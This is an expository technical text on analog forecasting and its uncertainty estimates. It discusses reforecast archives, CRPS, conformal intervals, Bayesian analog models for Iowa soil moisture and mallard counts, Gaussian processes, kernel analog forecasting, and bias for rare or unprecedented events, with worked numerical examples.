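Delle Monache and colleagues needed little more than a year of past forecasts, while Hamill and Whitaker used 25 years, mainly because they were forecasting different things. Hamill, Hagedorn and Whitaker (2008), in *Calibration of Probabilistic ECMWF and GFS Temperature and Precipitation Forecasts Using Reforecasts*, found that correcting temperature forecasts a few days ahead does not require a large archive, but that rainfall and longer-range temperature forecasts benefit from one. On most days at most places it doesn't rain much, so a short archive contains few useful matches for a wet forecast. They also found that corrected forecasts from the 1998 US model had more skill than uncorrected forecasts from ECMWF's 2005 model.

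A long archive takes a lot of computing, because forecasters have to rerun the model for thousands of past days every time it changes. Hamill and Whitaker suggested running a fixed model that needs less computing alongside the frequently updated one.

When the archive is short, methods that assume a shape for the distribution have an advantage because they have only a few numbers to estimate. One such method, ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), fits a curve whose center and width depend on the average and spread of an ensemble of computer forecasts. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared wind-speed forecasts from ECMWF's physical model and its machine-learned one at 9,246 stations, up to 15 days ahead, but only for July through November 2025. The study corrected the forecasts with EMOS and with quantile regression, which estimates chosen percentiles directly. It did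 not test analogs.

Comparisons of wind forecasts usually rely on the continuous ranked probability score, the CRPS. As *Statistical post-processing of operational dual-resolution wind-speed ensemble forecasts* (2025) explains, it is the Brier score added up over every possible threshold, so it doesn't depend on whether the user cares about winds of 5 or 15 meters per second. For k equally weighted outcomes and an observed value x, the formula in *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (2026) becomes

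CRPS = average of |yᵢ − x| − ½ · average of |yᵢ − yⱼ|,

where the second average runs over all pairs, including each outcome paired with itself. The first term measures how far the outcomes lie from the truth. The second gives credit for spread, so that a forecaster who is honestly uncertain loses less than one who is confidently wrong. If the river outcomes 5.2, 5.7 and 6.1 come before an observed height of 5.9, the first term is 0.37 and the second is 0.20. The score is 0.17, against 0.23 for their average used as a point forecast.

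### Wind and solar power

Several countries fine solar producers in proportion to the error in their next-day forecasts, so a producer can use the chance of exceeding each level of output to decide how much to promise. The method needs no model of the power plant, because an archive that pairs past weather forecasts with the plant's recorded output gives the distribution of power directly, including the effects of dirty panels or afternoon shadows.

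In *Analog versus multi-model ensemble forecasting*, Pappa, Theodoropoulos and colleagues (2023) applied analogs to a year of wind and solar radiation forecasts for Europe from several numerical models. The analogs significantly improved the forecasts. The study also compared the analog forecasts with averages of all the models, which require several forecasting centers instead of one model and its archive.

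Whether analogs beat an ensemble of physical forecasts depends on how well the physical forecasts have been corrected. Yang, Kong and colleagues, in *Comparing calibrated analog and dynamical ensemble solar forecasts*, noted that nobody had directly compared the two for solar forecasting. They applied the same statistical corrections to both and, according to pv magazine's *Ensemble techniques for solar energy forecasts* (2024), found advantages and disadvantages in each.

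### Space weather

Forecasters measure the solar wind, the stream of charged particles from the sun, at a point about 1.5 million kilometers from Earth. The particles reach Earth from there in less than an hour, so a longer warning requires forecasting the measurements themselves. Researchers introduced the analog ensemble for this purpose in 2017. They had no archive of model forecasts, so they matched recent observations with past ones, as traditional analog forecasters do.

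Simon, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Analog ensemble forecasts of solar wind parameters*, applied the method to measurements taken every 24 seconds, where earlier work had used hourly data. For each of 200 moments in 2004 and 2005, they compared the preceding 192 seconds with the rest of a record running to 2009 and used the 30 closest matches. The record included data from after each forecast date, which a real forecaster would not have had.

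The average of the analogs was about as accurate as persistence at short lead times and about as accurate as climatology at long ones. It did best against them in between, where persistence is becoming less accurate and climatology is not yet hard to beat. At the most favorable lead time for each quantity, it beat both baselines in 58 to 66 percent of cases. That lead time was about four days for wind speed but about four hours for the north–south component of the magnetic field. The typical error for that component was 92 percent of its typical size, so the forecast was barely better than always predicting zero.

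Averaging the 30 analogs also weakened the rapid fluctuations, because peaks in some analogs coincided with troughs in others. In the north–south field, fluctuations lasting about 100 seconds kept only a third of their real strength. Simon and colleagues raised this to about 62 percent by taking the typical strength of each frequency from the individual analogs and its timing from their average, but this slightly increased the error. The loss affects only forecasters who need a single curve, since the 30 separate outcomes keep their fluctuations.

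### Neural networks in the search

The distance formula in the analog ensemble requires a weight for each variable, and forecasters usually find the weights by trying every combination. If the weights are multiples of a tenth and add up to one, four variables allow 286 combinations and ten allow 92,378. According to Penn State, the number of combinations limits how many variables forecasters can use, and the formula also ignores relationships among the variables.

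Hu and colleagues replaced the formula with a neural network that uses more than 300 variables to learn which forecasts are alike, according to the university's release *Machine learning technology boosts analog weather forecasting* (2023). In forecasts of wind speed and solar radiation, the network generally outperformed the formula, corrected large errors better and gained more from a longer archive.

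*Analogue Forecast System for Daily Precipitation Prediction Using Autoencoder Feature Extraction* (2025) describes a system for forecasting daily rainfall in Hong Kong. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress data and then reconstruct it, condenses 60 features of the ECMWF forecast before the search. The system then finds the 25 closest past cases and predicts a rainfall category from their similarity and from how often each category occurred. Forecasters can look up the 25 dates and judge whether the resemblance is convincing. The system depends heavily on the accuracy of the ECMWF forecast, because the analogs can't compensate when the model misplaces a storm in a way it never has before.

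Other researchers have trained a neural network to reproduce the corrections that an analog ensemble would make. This avoids searching the archive for each forecast, which matters for a global system with a long archive and a tight schedule, but forecasters no longer get a list of the matching past dates.

### Intervals with a stated coverage

The range of 21 analog outcomes should contain the true value 91 percent of the time, but only if the present case is interchangeable with the analogs. Conformal prediction doesn't need this condition and uses past forecast errors instead. Its simplest case is the rule that the largest of 19 past test errors gives a 95 percent interval. Conformal prediction works with any forecasting method and needs only that the order of the cases carries no information, a condition statisticians call exchangeability.

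The simple version gives every forecast interval the same width. *Regression Conformal Prediction with Nearest Neighbours* (Papadopoulos, Vovk and Gammerman, 2014) develops six versions for nearest-neighbor forecasts. Each divides every past error by a measure of how difficult that case was, such as the distance to its neighbors or the spread of their outcomes.

The four rEDM forecasts discussed earlier had errors of 0.004, 0.010, 0.013 and 0.103. The next error therefore has a one-in-five chance of being larger than 0.103, and the forecast plus or minus 0.103 is an 80 percent interval. Dividing each error by its spread gives 0.16, 0.32, 0.17 and 0.40, so the interval becomes 0.40 times the spread on each side. That is 0.010 for a forecast with a spread of 0.025 and 0.103 for one with a spread of 0.258. The coverage is still 80 percent, but the interval is ten times narrower for the easier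 case. The spread was several times too large, but that does no harm here because only its ranking of the cases has to be roughly right.

In a time series, each value depends on earlier ones, so exchangeability fails and the guarantee no longer applies. Tajmouati, El Wahbi and Dakkoun (2021), in *Applying Regression Conformal Prediction with Nearest Neighbors to time series data*, tested whether the intervals work anyway. They used monthly milk production in the United Kingdom from 1968 to 2020, with the last fifth of the record set aside for testing. Their one-month-ahead intervals contained the outcome 91.3 percent of the time for a target of 90 percent, and 96.9 percent for a target of 95. In simulated series, the intervals were slightly too wide, with 97 to 98 percent coverage for a target of 95. The nearest-neighbor forecasts were about as accurate as those from two standard statistical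 methods, and conformal intervals around one of those methods also had coverage close to the target.

*A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) notes that even where exchangeability holds, the coverage of prediction intervals is an average over all cases and does not apply to each kind of case. For example, if nine days in ten are calm and the intervals contain the outcome on 95 percent of them, they can miss it on more than half of the stormy days and still reach 90 percent overall. Scaling the intervals by the spread of the analogs usually narrows this gap, because stormy days tend to have a larger spread, but it is not guaranteed to close it.

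## How is uncertainty built in when the method becomes a statistical model?

The probability found by counting outcomes can change with the choice of k, distance and embedding vector. A statistical model can treat these settings as unknown, estimate from the data how probable each value is, and include that uncertainty in the forecast. McDermott and Wikle did this for analog forecasting with a Bayesian model, which starts with a probability for every possible value of each unknown and revises those probabilities using the data.

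### The Bayesian analog model

Their model adds a bell-curve error with variance σ² to the usual weighted average of past outcomes. The weight of each of the k closest past states depends on its distance d from the present one:

weight = exp(−d²/(2θ)), scaled so that the weights add up to one.

The kernel width θ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. For soil moisture in Iowa, McDermott and Wikle gave the four unknowns these starting probabilities, or priors:

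| Unknown | Prior |
|---|---|
| Number of analogs, k | 1 to 15, all equally probable |
| Length of the matched sequence | 2 to 24 months, all equally probable |
| Kernel width, θ | Any positive number, with small values favored |
| Error variance, σ² | Any positive number, with almost no preference |

Bayes' rule then revises the priors:

probability of the settings given the data ∝ prior probability × probability of the data given the settings.

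To calculate the last factor, McDermott and Wikle forecast each year from 1965 to 2001 in turn, using the other years back to 1915, and worked out how probable the actual outcome was under the model. Settings that forecast past years well become more probable.

Small differences in accuracy can make one value of k much more probable than another. Suppose σ² is 1, and one value of k has a mean squared error of 1.0 over the 37 years while another has 1.1. The first is then exp(37 × 0.1/2), or about six, times as probable as the second. But the Iowa model forecasts five numbers for each year and treats their errors as independent. If the same gap held across all 185 numbers, the first value would be about 10,000 times as probable, and the model would in effect use a single k.

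No formula gives the revised probabilities directly, so McDermott and Wikle used Markov chain Monte Carlo. They ran 5,000 steps and discarded the first 500. Each remaining step produced one combination of settings and one forecast, including a random error. These 4,500 forecasts form the predictive distribution, and the range from their 2.5th to 97.5th percentile is a 95 percent interval.

The variance of this distribution has two parts:

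total variance = average σ² + variance of the forecasts across settings.

The earlier fish-count example shows what the second part adds. The forecast was 5 with one value in the embedding vector and 7.8 with two. If the data made both embeddings equally probable and σ were 1, the combined forecast would have a mean of 6.4 and a standard deviation of 1.7, and its distribution would have two peaks. A forecaster who chose only the second embedding would report 7.8 with a standard deviation of 1.

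### Matching the shape of a sequence

McDermott and Wikle predicted maps of soil moisture in Iowa, but they chose the analogs by Pacific sea surface temperature, which affects North American weather months later. They reduced each month's temperature map to 12 numbers, one for each of 12 patterns that together accounted for about 72 percent of the variation. A state was the sequence of these numbers over several months.

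They compared paths using the Procrustes distance, which is the gap left after rotating the past path and stretching or shrinking it to lie as close as possible to the present one. Suppose there are only two patterns. Over the last three months, the first went from −1 to 0 to 1 while the second stayed at 0. In a past sequence, the first stayed at 0 while the second went from −2 to 0 to 2. The ordinary distance between these paths is 3.2, but the Procrustes distance is 0 because rotating the past path by a quarter turn and halving its size makes it match the present one.

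McDermott and Wikle wanted analogs that were moving in the same way as the present state, and the Procrustes distance gave better forecasts than the ordinary one. But the two paths in the example involve different ocean patterns, so they may not have the same effect on Iowa. The published formula also gives the same distance to a past sequence and to that sequence with every sign reversed, because a rotation can reverse the signs. A cooling of the Pacific can therefore count as a close match for a warming, although the two tend to have opposite effects on the weather.

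### Soil moisture in Iowa

The test covered average soil moisture over 11 days in mid-May, when Iowa's farmers plant corn. A hydrological model had calculated the moisture at 4,053 points. McDermott and Wikle divided the points among the state's nine crop reporting districts, fitted a separate model to each district, and forecast the moisture for 2002 to 2008 one, three and six months ahead.

They compared four versions of their model with eight other methods. The versions differed in how they condensed the maps or chose the analogs. The other methods were a regression on sea temperatures, constructed analogs, two regressions on earlier years' soil moisture, climatology, persistence from the previous May, persistence from April, and a random forest. The table gives the mean squared error of the main version and four competing methods, averaged over the nine districts.

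| Method | 1 month ahead | 3 months ahead | 6 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian analogs, main version | 5.05 | 5.49 | 4.58 |
| Constructed analogs | 6.05 | 4.03 | 6.22 |
| Regression on sea temperatures | 6.15 | 4.16 | 5.95 |
| Random forest | 4.46 | 6.05 | 5.38 |
| Climatology | 4.94 | 4.94 | 4.94 |

Six months ahead, the lead time that matters most to farmers, the lowest error in every district came from one of the four Bayesian versions. But the best version varied by district, and a forecaster would have had to choose one in advance. The main version alone beat all eight rivals in six of the nine districts. Its average error was 7 percent below climatology's, and its anomaly correlation averaged 0.23, the same as the linear regression's.

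Three months ahead, the linear methods were clearly better, and constructed analogs had the lowest error in six districts. One month ahead, the random forest was the most accurate on average. At both of these lead times the main Bayesian version did worse than climatology.

McDermott and Wikle suspect that nonlinear methods did better at some lead times because the response to sea temperatures is more nonlinear there. Chance is at least as plausible an explanation. Constructed analogs had a much larger error in April forecasts than in February ones, even though April forecasts use more recent data. The comparison covers only seven years, and the nine districts are far from independent tests because neighboring districts share most of their weather.

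### Counting ducks

A bell-curve error suits soil moisture but not counts, which are whole numbers and never negative. *A hierarchical spatiotemporal analog forecasting model for count data* (McDermott, Wikle and Millspaugh, 2017) therefore adds a layer in which each count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The analogs forecast the mean at each site instead of the count.

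The model was applied to mallards. Every spring, American and Canadian crews fly fixed routes over the northern breeding grounds and count the ducks. The data covered 1,067 sites from 1970 to 2014. Where ducks settle depends on how wet the land is, which depends partly on the Pacific, so the analogs were again past sequences of sea surface temperature, this time 30 to 60 months long. The forecasts were for one year ahead.

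McDermott and colleagues summarized the duck counts by 14 patterns containing no negative numbers, so that no forecast could be negative. They tried two ways of condensing the sea temperatures, one linear and one nonlinear. They compared their forecasts with those of a Poisson model in which the duck patterns change from year to year by a linear rule. The table gives the mean squared error per site.

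| Year | Analogs, linear patterns | Analogs, nonlinear patterns | Linear Poisson model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 58.8 | 62.6 | Not run |
| 2009 | 63.1 | 70.1 | 73.4 |
| 2014 | 59.7 | 57.8 | 70.0 |

The analog models reduced the error by 5 to 17 percent. In the better 2009 forecast, the typical error was about 7.9 per site, compared with 8.6 for the rival. Cutting the library to the 15 years before 2009 raised the mean squared error from 63.1 to 69.9, still below the rival's.

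The 1999 forecast is a weaker test because its library included later years. It still reproduced an unusual pattern in which many mallards passed over the southern part of the region and settled farther north, possibly because of drought linked to La Niña, the cold counterpart of El Niño. McDermott and colleagues report similar results for several other years. They did not compare the model with climatology or persistence, so it is unknown how much it improves on simple forecasts.

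### How rigorous are the intervals?

McDermott and colleagues describe their approach as a rigorous way to quantify uncertainty. It accounts for the choice of k, kernel width and sequence length. But the intervals also depend on the rest of the model, and three features of the model probably make some intervals too narrow.

The model uses the same error variance σ² for every forecast, however good the match. Suppose the three closest analogs lead to the outcomes 5.7, 6.1 and 5.2, and θ is 0.1. If the analogs lie at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the forecast is 5.70. If they lie at 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, close to the maximum on the model's scale, it is 5.76. Because the weights always add up to one and σ² stays the same, neither the forecast nor σ² shows that the second set of analogs barely resembles the present.

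The Iowa intervals varied in width from year to year. In this model, the width can change only with how much the predictions differ across settings. A poor match widens the interval if different settings select analogs with different outcomes, but not if they all select the same poor analogs. A variance that increases with distance would fit the same framework, but neither study used one.

Condensing the maps also leaves out some of the uncertainty. The Iowa model forecasts five soil-moisture patterns per district and converts them back into a map, so the interval for an individual location excludes variation that those patterns cannot represent. McDermott and Wikle list this among the problems for later work.

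In the mallard model, the forecast step appears to omit a source of error that the training step includes. During training, the strength of each duck pattern equals the weighted average of its past values plus a random error, but the published forecast formula leaves out the random error. That leaves only the Poisson noise and the uncertainty about the settings and past patterns. McDermott and colleagues give the same formula in the preprint, so a typesetting mistake is unlikely, although the software may have used a different formula.

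The omission could make the forecast intervals much too narrow. If the forecast mean at a site is 9 ducks, Poisson noise alone has a standard deviation of 3 and gives a 95 percent interval of 4 to 15. If the true mean also varies around its forecast with a standard deviation of 4, the count's standard deviation is √(9 + 16) = 5, and that interval contains the count only about three-quarters of the time.

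The reported errors suggest that the extra variation is real. If Poisson noise were the only source of error, the mean squared error would roughly equal the average count. The reported values near 60 would then require an average of about 60 ducks per site, which is hard to reconcile with the many zeros in the data. The researchers acknowledge that the zeros probably violate the Poisson assumption and suggest a distribution that allows for extra zeros.

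Neither study reports how often its intervals contained the outcome, which would settle the question. For Iowa, McDermott and Wikle plotted 63 intervals at the 95 percent level, one for the average of each district in each test year, and about three of them should miss the outcome. They describe the trends as correct in most districts, with notable exceptions, and some of the intervals as wide and highly skewed. For the mallards, McDermott and colleagues write that a majority of the counts fell within the 95 percent intervals. A majority could be as few as 534 of the 1,067 sites in a given year, when about 1,014 should have had counts within the intervals.

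### Gaussian processes: wider intervals far from the data

A Gaussian process makes the uncertainty depend on how close the past states are. The forecaster assumes that the average outcomes of any group of states jointly follow a bell-curve distribution, and that the outcomes of similar states are strongly correlated. In the common version, the correlation between two states a distance d apart is

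correlation = exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)),

where the length scale ℓ sets how far the influence of a past case reaches. Let K be the table of correlations among the past states, and let k be the list of correlations between the present state and each past one. If μ is the long-term average, s² the variance of average outcomes around it and σ² the variance of the noise, then

forecast = μ + s²kᵀ(s²K + σ²I)⁻¹(y − μ),

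variance = s² + σ² − s⁴kᵀ(s²K + σ²I)⁻¹k.

Here y is the list of past outcomes and I is the identity matrix. As in analog forecasting, the forecast is a weighted sum of past outcomes, with weights that depend on similarity. The weights also account for similarity among the past states, so two nearly identical cases do not count as two separate pieces of evidence. The weights can be negative and need not add up to one.

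Suppose the library holds only the three cases from the original worked example, in which 5.1, 4.8 and 5.3 led to 5.7, 6.1 and 5.2 respectively. Let μ = 5.4, s = 1, σ = 0.2 and ℓ = 0.5. The table compares the two methods for three present states.

| Present state | Average of the three analogs | Spread of their outcomes | Gaussian process forecast | Its standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 5.67 | 0.45 | 5.83 | 0.25 |
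| 6.0 | 5.67 | 0.45 | 5.05 | 0.91 |
| 8.0 | 5.67 | 0.45 | 5.40 | 1.02 |

The three analogs are the same in every row, so ordinary analog forecasting gives the same forecast and spread in each. The Gaussian process gives a narrow interval at 5.0, where it has data on both sides. At 8.0 its forecast returns to the long-term average and its interval is widest. The width there comes entirely from s and σ, so if those are wrong, the interval is wrong too.

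Stephan Munch and coauthors brought Gaussian processes into fisheries research in 2005. *Avoiding tipping points in fisheries management through Gaussian Process Dynamic Programming* (Boettiger, Mangel and Munch, 2014) tested whether the wider intervals lead to better decisions. The researchers simulated a fish stock that collapses if it falls below a threshold, and gave the manager 40 observations in which the stock never came near that threshold. The manager could fit three population equations, one of them correct, or use a Gaussian process. Like McDermott and Wikle, the researchers put priors on the length scale and the noise and estimated both from the data.

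All three equations fitted the observations closely. The standard criteria for choosing among them favored the wrong ones, and two of the three criteria favored an equation with no threshold. Harvesting according to that equation drove the stock to extinction. Harvesting according to the Gaussian process did nearly as well as harvesting with the true equation and its parameters known. According to the researchers, the Gaussian process did better because it did not underestimate the uncertainty at low stock levels, where there were no data.

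They checked the result in 96 scenarios, but each was a simulation of a single population with the same kind of threshold. They also built in one biological fact, that a stock of zero stays at zero. The experiment measured the value of decisions, not how often the intervals contained the outcome.

Boettiger and colleagues used only the current stock as the state. Replacing the current stock with an embedding vector turns the method into a probabilistic form of empirical dynamic modeling, which ecologists can fit with the R package gpEDM. The package is now common enough to serve as a benchmark, and *Recovering complex ecological dynamics from time series using state-space universal dynamic equations* (2024) compares its method with gpEDM models that use three values in the embedding vector.

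In systems with many variables, past states are far apart, so every interval would be wide. To address this, Wan and Sapsis (2016), in *Reduced-space Gaussian Process Regression for Data-Driven Probabilistic Forecast of Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, describe the system with a few variables and count the effect of the omitted ones as part of the uncertainty. In parts of the attractor with too few past states for a Gaussian process, they switch to a simpler scheme that reproduces the system's long-term statistics.

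The intervals still depend on the assumptions. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic forecast of nonlinear dynamical systems with uncertainty quantification*, found that the uncertainty estimates in their examples were accurate when the model was right, but that a wrong model or wrong inputs could make them less so. Once the forecaster has fixed the settings, the variance in the formula depends on where the past states lie and not on their outcomes. If the outcomes had been 2, 5 and 10, the standard deviations in the table would be the same. The variance from a Gaussian process of this kind can therefore show where data are scarce, but not that some states are harder to forecast than others.

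### Kernel analog forecasting: predicting the error

Kernel analog forecasting estimates uncertainty from the errors of past forecasts. It grew out of the weighted analogs of Zhao and Giannakis and averages over all past states, with weights that vary smoothly with the present state. Burov, Giannakis and colleagues (2020) note in *Kernel Analog Forecasting* that following only the closest analog makes forecasts jump, because a tiny change in the present state can make a different past state the closest.

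With enough data, the method converges to the conditional mean, the average of everything that follows states that look like the present one. No other forecast based on the same observations has a smaller expected squared error, as *Bridging data science and dynamical systems theory* (2020) explains. Alexander and Giannakis (2019), in *Operator-Theoretic Framework for Forecasting Nonlinear Time Series with Kernel Analog Techniques*, proved the convergence for systems whose long-term statistics do not change. They also showed how to estimate the conditional variance, which measures how widely the outcomes vary around that average:

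1. Forecast the outcome of every past state in the library.
2. Square the error of each forecast.
3. Treat the squared errors as if they were the outcomes, and forecast the squared error for the present state.

Suppose the forecasts for the three analogs in the worked example had errors of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. With the earlier weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the estimated variance is 0.665 × 0.04 + 0.245 × 0.25 + 0.090 × 0.09 = 0.096, and the standard deviation is 0.31. Larger past errors in this part of the attractor would give a larger estimate.

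The same procedure gives the probability of exceeding a threshold, as a weighted version of counting the outcomes above it.

The method's actual weights can be negative, which causes problems in both calculations. With weights of 1.2, −0.3 and 0.1, the estimated variance in the example is −0.018, which is impossible. Alexander and Giannakis drop the minus sign before taking the square root, which gives a usable standard deviation of 0.13 but has no clear justification. They set probabilities below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1. The errors in step 2 also come from the same data that produced the forecasts, so they tend to be too small when the library is short.

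Alexander and Giannakis tested the method on Lorenz's 1963 model with 64,000 past states and another 64,000 for checking, first with all three variables observed and then with only the first. Averaged over the test states, the estimated error agreed with the actual error as the lead time grew. The estimates were therefore the right size on average, which is often not true of the spread of analogs, but individual estimates could still have been wrong.

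Burov and colleagues looked at individual starting states. Their main example is a variable with two stable positions, near −1 and +1, which a fast, unobserved chaotic system keeps pushing. Someone who sees only the variable cannot predict its path, because the pushes look like random noise. The method estimated the mean and variance of the possible paths from 40,000 observations, and both closely matched those from 10,000 simulated paths. The estimated uncertainty grew faster when the variable started at 0, where a small push decides which way it goes, than when it started at −1.1.

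When the hidden system was no faster than the variable, forecasts from the variable alone were poor even at very short lead times. Adding the hidden push to the observed state made them accurate for about three time units. In both cases, a band of two standard deviations on either side of the forecast contained the true path. Burov and colleagues found the same in a larger model with periodic, nearly periodic and chaotic behavior. The bands were wide enough in these examples, but they may have been wider than necessary.

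Platzer and Chapron found that estimating a spread takes several times as many past states as estimating an average, which makes most real records too short for this approach.

A mean and a variance can also describe the outcomes badly. At long lead times, the forecast for the variable with two stable positions settles at 0, its long-term average. The variable spends most of its time near −1 or +1, and 0 is the least likely value between them. A forecaster can avoid this problem by calculating the probability of exceeding many thresholds, which recovers the whole distribution, including both peaks.

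## What happens when the present has no precedent?

An average of past outcomes cannot be higher than the highest of them or lower than the lowest, so ordinary analog forecasting never predicts a value outside the record. If the weights are positive and add up to one, and M is the highest outcome in the library, then

forecast = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₖyₖ ≤ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ) · M = M.

Likewise, the average cannot fall below the lowest outcome. Counting the outcomes above a threshold instead of averaging them has the same limit, because the count is zero for any threshold above M.

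Suppose a flooding river rises by 20 percent a day. The library contains three past days, when the river stood at 4.0, 5.0 and 6.0 meters and rose to 4.8, 6.0 and 7.2 meters the next day. Today the river is at a record 8.0 meters, so tomorrow it will reach 9.6. The equal average of the three outcomes is 6.0 meters. Weighting them by exp(−d/d_min), where d is each analog's distance from today's level and d_min is the smallest of these distances, gives 6.4, and using only the closest analog gives 7.2. All three forecasts are below today's level, so they wrongly predict that the river will fall.

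### Methods that can go beyond the record

Some variants of the method avoid the limit because they average something other than outcomes or allow negative weights. The table shows them applied to the river.

| Method | Calculation | Forecast (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the outcomes | (4.8 + 6.0 + 7.2) / 3 | 6.0 |
| Average of the changes | 8.0 + (0.8 + 1.0 + 1.2) / 3 | 9.0 |
| Constructed analog from the two closest days | 3 × 7.2 − 2 × 6.0 | 9.6 |
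| Regression, including the S-map | 1.2 × 8.0 | 9.6 |

The constructed analog uses weights of 3 and −2 because three times 6.0 minus twice 5.0 gives today's 8.0. Its forecast is exactly right here, but only because the river keeps rising at the same rate. If the water spills over the banks at 8.5 meters and spreads across the fields, the river might reach only 8.7 meters. The regression and the constructed analog would then both be 0.9 meters too high, and nothing in the library could have revealed the problem.

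Large weights also magnify errors in the data. If each recorded outcome is typically off by 0.1 meters, independently of the others, the plain average of two outcomes is typically off by about 0.07 meters. With weights of 3 and −2, the typical error is 0.1 × √(9 + 4) = 0.36 meters, about five times as large. Averaging the changes avoids large weights, but it can produce impossible values, like the negative salmon population that Edwards and colleagues forecast.

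The S-map becomes less local when the present state lies far outside the record. It weights each past state by its distance relative to the average distance, and from far away all past states are about equally distant. The weights then become nearly equal, so the S-map extends a straight line fitted to the whole record.

Chaining short forecasts goes beyond the record in a more limited way. In *Stochastic Ensemble Climate Forecast with an Analogue Model*, Yiou and Déandréis find the 20 past days whose pressure map over the North Atlantic or Western Europe most resembles today's. They pick one at random, favoring close matches and similar calendar dates, take the day after it as tomorrow, and repeat the search from there. Every simulated day comes from the record, but a chain can contain more hot days in a row than ever occurred, so its ten-day average can be higher than any observed. Favoring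 close matches and similar dates makes impossible sequences less likely but doesn't exclude them.

Each forecast used 100 chains to predict averages over the next 5 to 80 days, and the forecasts were tested on the period from 1970 to 2010. They had significant skill at every length but could not outperform numerical weather prediction.

When the long-term average is changing, a forecaster can average the analogs' departures from a moving average, such as the average of the preceding 30 years, and add the result to the current moving average. Suppose three analogs led to temperatures of 17.0, 18.0 and 16.5°C when the moving average was 14.0, 15.0 and 14.5°C. The departures are 3.0, 3.0 and 2.0°C, which average 2.7°C. If the moving average is now 16.0°C, the forecast is 18.7°C, higher than all three past temperatures.

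This assumes that departures from the average are as large in the new climate as in the old one. A moving average also lags behind the climate. If the analogs come from a period without warming, and temperatures now rise by 0.03°C a year, a 30-year average is about 0.45°C too low today, and so is the forecast.

### Strong winds and heavy cloud

Forecasts become biased well before the present goes beyond the record. The analog ensemble, which collects the observations that followed similar past computer forecasts, tends to underestimate strong winds. Weaker cases are more common, as with Hamill and Whitaker's rainfall forecasts, so most of the closest past forecasts are weaker than today's. Matching by rank does not help if today's forecast is the strongest in the archive.

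Alessandrini, Delle Monache and colleagues (2018), in *Improving the Analog Ensemble Wind Power Forecasts for Rare Events*, found that the error depends on the gap between the current forecast and the average of the matched ones. In the simplest version of their correction, they add this gap to every past observation. The version that Odak Plenković, Schicker and colleagues (2020), in *Analog-based post-processing of the ALADIN-LAEF ensemble predictions in complex terrain*, applied multiplies the gap by a slope:

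corrected outcome = yᵢ + b · (f − f̄),

where f is the current forecast, f̄ is the average of the matched past forecasts, and b is the slope of a regression of observed winds on forecast winds.

Suppose the computer predicts a wind of 20 meters per second, the closest past forecasts were 14, 15 and 16, and the observed winds were 13, 14 and 15. The uncorrected average is 14. If b is 0.9, the correction adds 0.9 × (20 − 15) = 4.5 to each outcome, which gives 17.5, 18.5 and 19.5 and raises the average to 18.5. The corrected values can exceed the record because the method now extrapolates along a line, so it carries the same risk as regression. A straight line would be wrong for a wind farm's power output, because a turbine already running at full power produces no more when the wind strengthens. Alessandrini and colleagues therefore calculate the adjustment from the turbines' power curve.

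*Improving the analog ensemble wind speed forecasts for rare events* (2019) tested the correction at more than 500 stations in the United States. The low bias was larger for rarer winds and shorter archives. The correction reduced it significantly and improved the continuous ranked probability score for winds above 10 meters per second, mainly by making the probabilities more reliable.

Odak Plenković and colleagues applied the correction at 29 Austrian stations, using 17 analogs from a two-year archive. They corrected a forecast only if it was above the 95th percentile of the model's past forecasts, because a lower threshold can make the adjustments small and noisy. For high winds, the analogs had significantly more skill than ensemble model output statistics, which fits a curve to each forecast.

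Even so, the average of the analogs varied less than the observed wind in January 2018. Depending on the version, its standard deviation was 0.37 to 0.50 meters per second below the observed value of about 3.3. The curve-fitting method's standard deviation was also too low, by 0.32 to 0.45, so most of the gap probably comes from the smoothing in any average forecast rather than a weakness specific to analogs.

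The correction cannot fix errors in timing. In *Evaluation of analog-based post-processing*, Odak Plenkovic, Kozul and Vujec studied wind forecasts in Croatia, where the bora, a cold and gusty wind, strikes the Adriatic coast. They found that large errors came mainly from brief lulls within a windstorm or from storms that began or ended late. The correction led to more frequent forecasts of rare winds and in some cases improved them.

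Solar forecasts can be biased at both ends of the range. *Predicting rare events of solar power production with the analog ensemble* (2022) found biases at two plants in Kuwait on very cloudy days and on days with unusually clean air, because the archive held few good matches. In one example from forecasts for the contiguous United States, Alessandrini (2023) showed an area under thick cloud where solar radiation was below 100 watts per square meter. The analog method removed every value below 50 from the forecast map, and a correction for rare events restored them.

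Analog forecasts of extremes are sometimes too high. Krouma and Messori (2026), in *Ensemble forecasts of isolated and compound wind and precipitation extremes in Europe*, used chained analogs to forecast heavy rain and strong wind up to ten days ahead. In the results for nine locations reported in *ECS Spotlight*, a summary of the study on the European Geosciences Union's blog, the method often correctly predicted that an extreme would occur. It also generally represented the uncertainty more realistically than the ECMWF ensemble, whose range was sometimes too narrow. But it overestimated the strength of some of the most intense events. The method cannot predict a value larger than the largest in the record, but it can overestimate any event smaller than that.

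A better measure of similarity may find better matches for rare weather. *Weather Analogs with a Machine Learning Similarity Metric for Renewable Resource Forecasting* (2021) attributes part of the bias in forecasts of extreme winds and heat waves to the usual distance formula and replaces it with a neural network. The forecasts still consist of past observations, so they cannot fall outside the range of those observations.

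### A warming climate

Old outcomes can mislead even when the archive has many close matches. Suppose afternoon temperatures after a certain weather pattern follow a bell curve with a mean of 25°C and a standard deviation of 3°C. The chance of 31°C or more is 2.3 percent. If climate warming raises the mean by 1.5°C, the chance rises to 6.7 percent. A forecaster with hundreds of analogs from before the warming would still report about 2 percent, and closer matches from the same period would not help.

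*A Comparison between Analog Ensemble and Convolutional Neural Network Empirical-Statistical Downscaling Techniques* (Rozoff and Alessandrini, 2022) lists a changing climate and the inability to go beyond the historical range among the known limitations of analog methods. Its experiment suggests that some relationships hold over time. Rozoff and Alessandrini used analogs from April 2013 to 2017 to add local detail to simulated April winds in southern Missouri for 1988 to 2012. The average absolute error in the east–west wind was 0.019 meters per second, against 0.052 for simple interpolation. But this is an easy test of changing conditions, because local winds depend heavily on the terrain, which stayed the same, and the lead time was zero.

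Temperature is harder to forecast. Even after Acosta Navarro and colleagues corrected the analogs' warming trend, their four-year forecasts had larger errors than a plain average of the simulations. Simulations do at least raise the upper limit on forecast temperatures, because they can contain hotter weather than any observational record.

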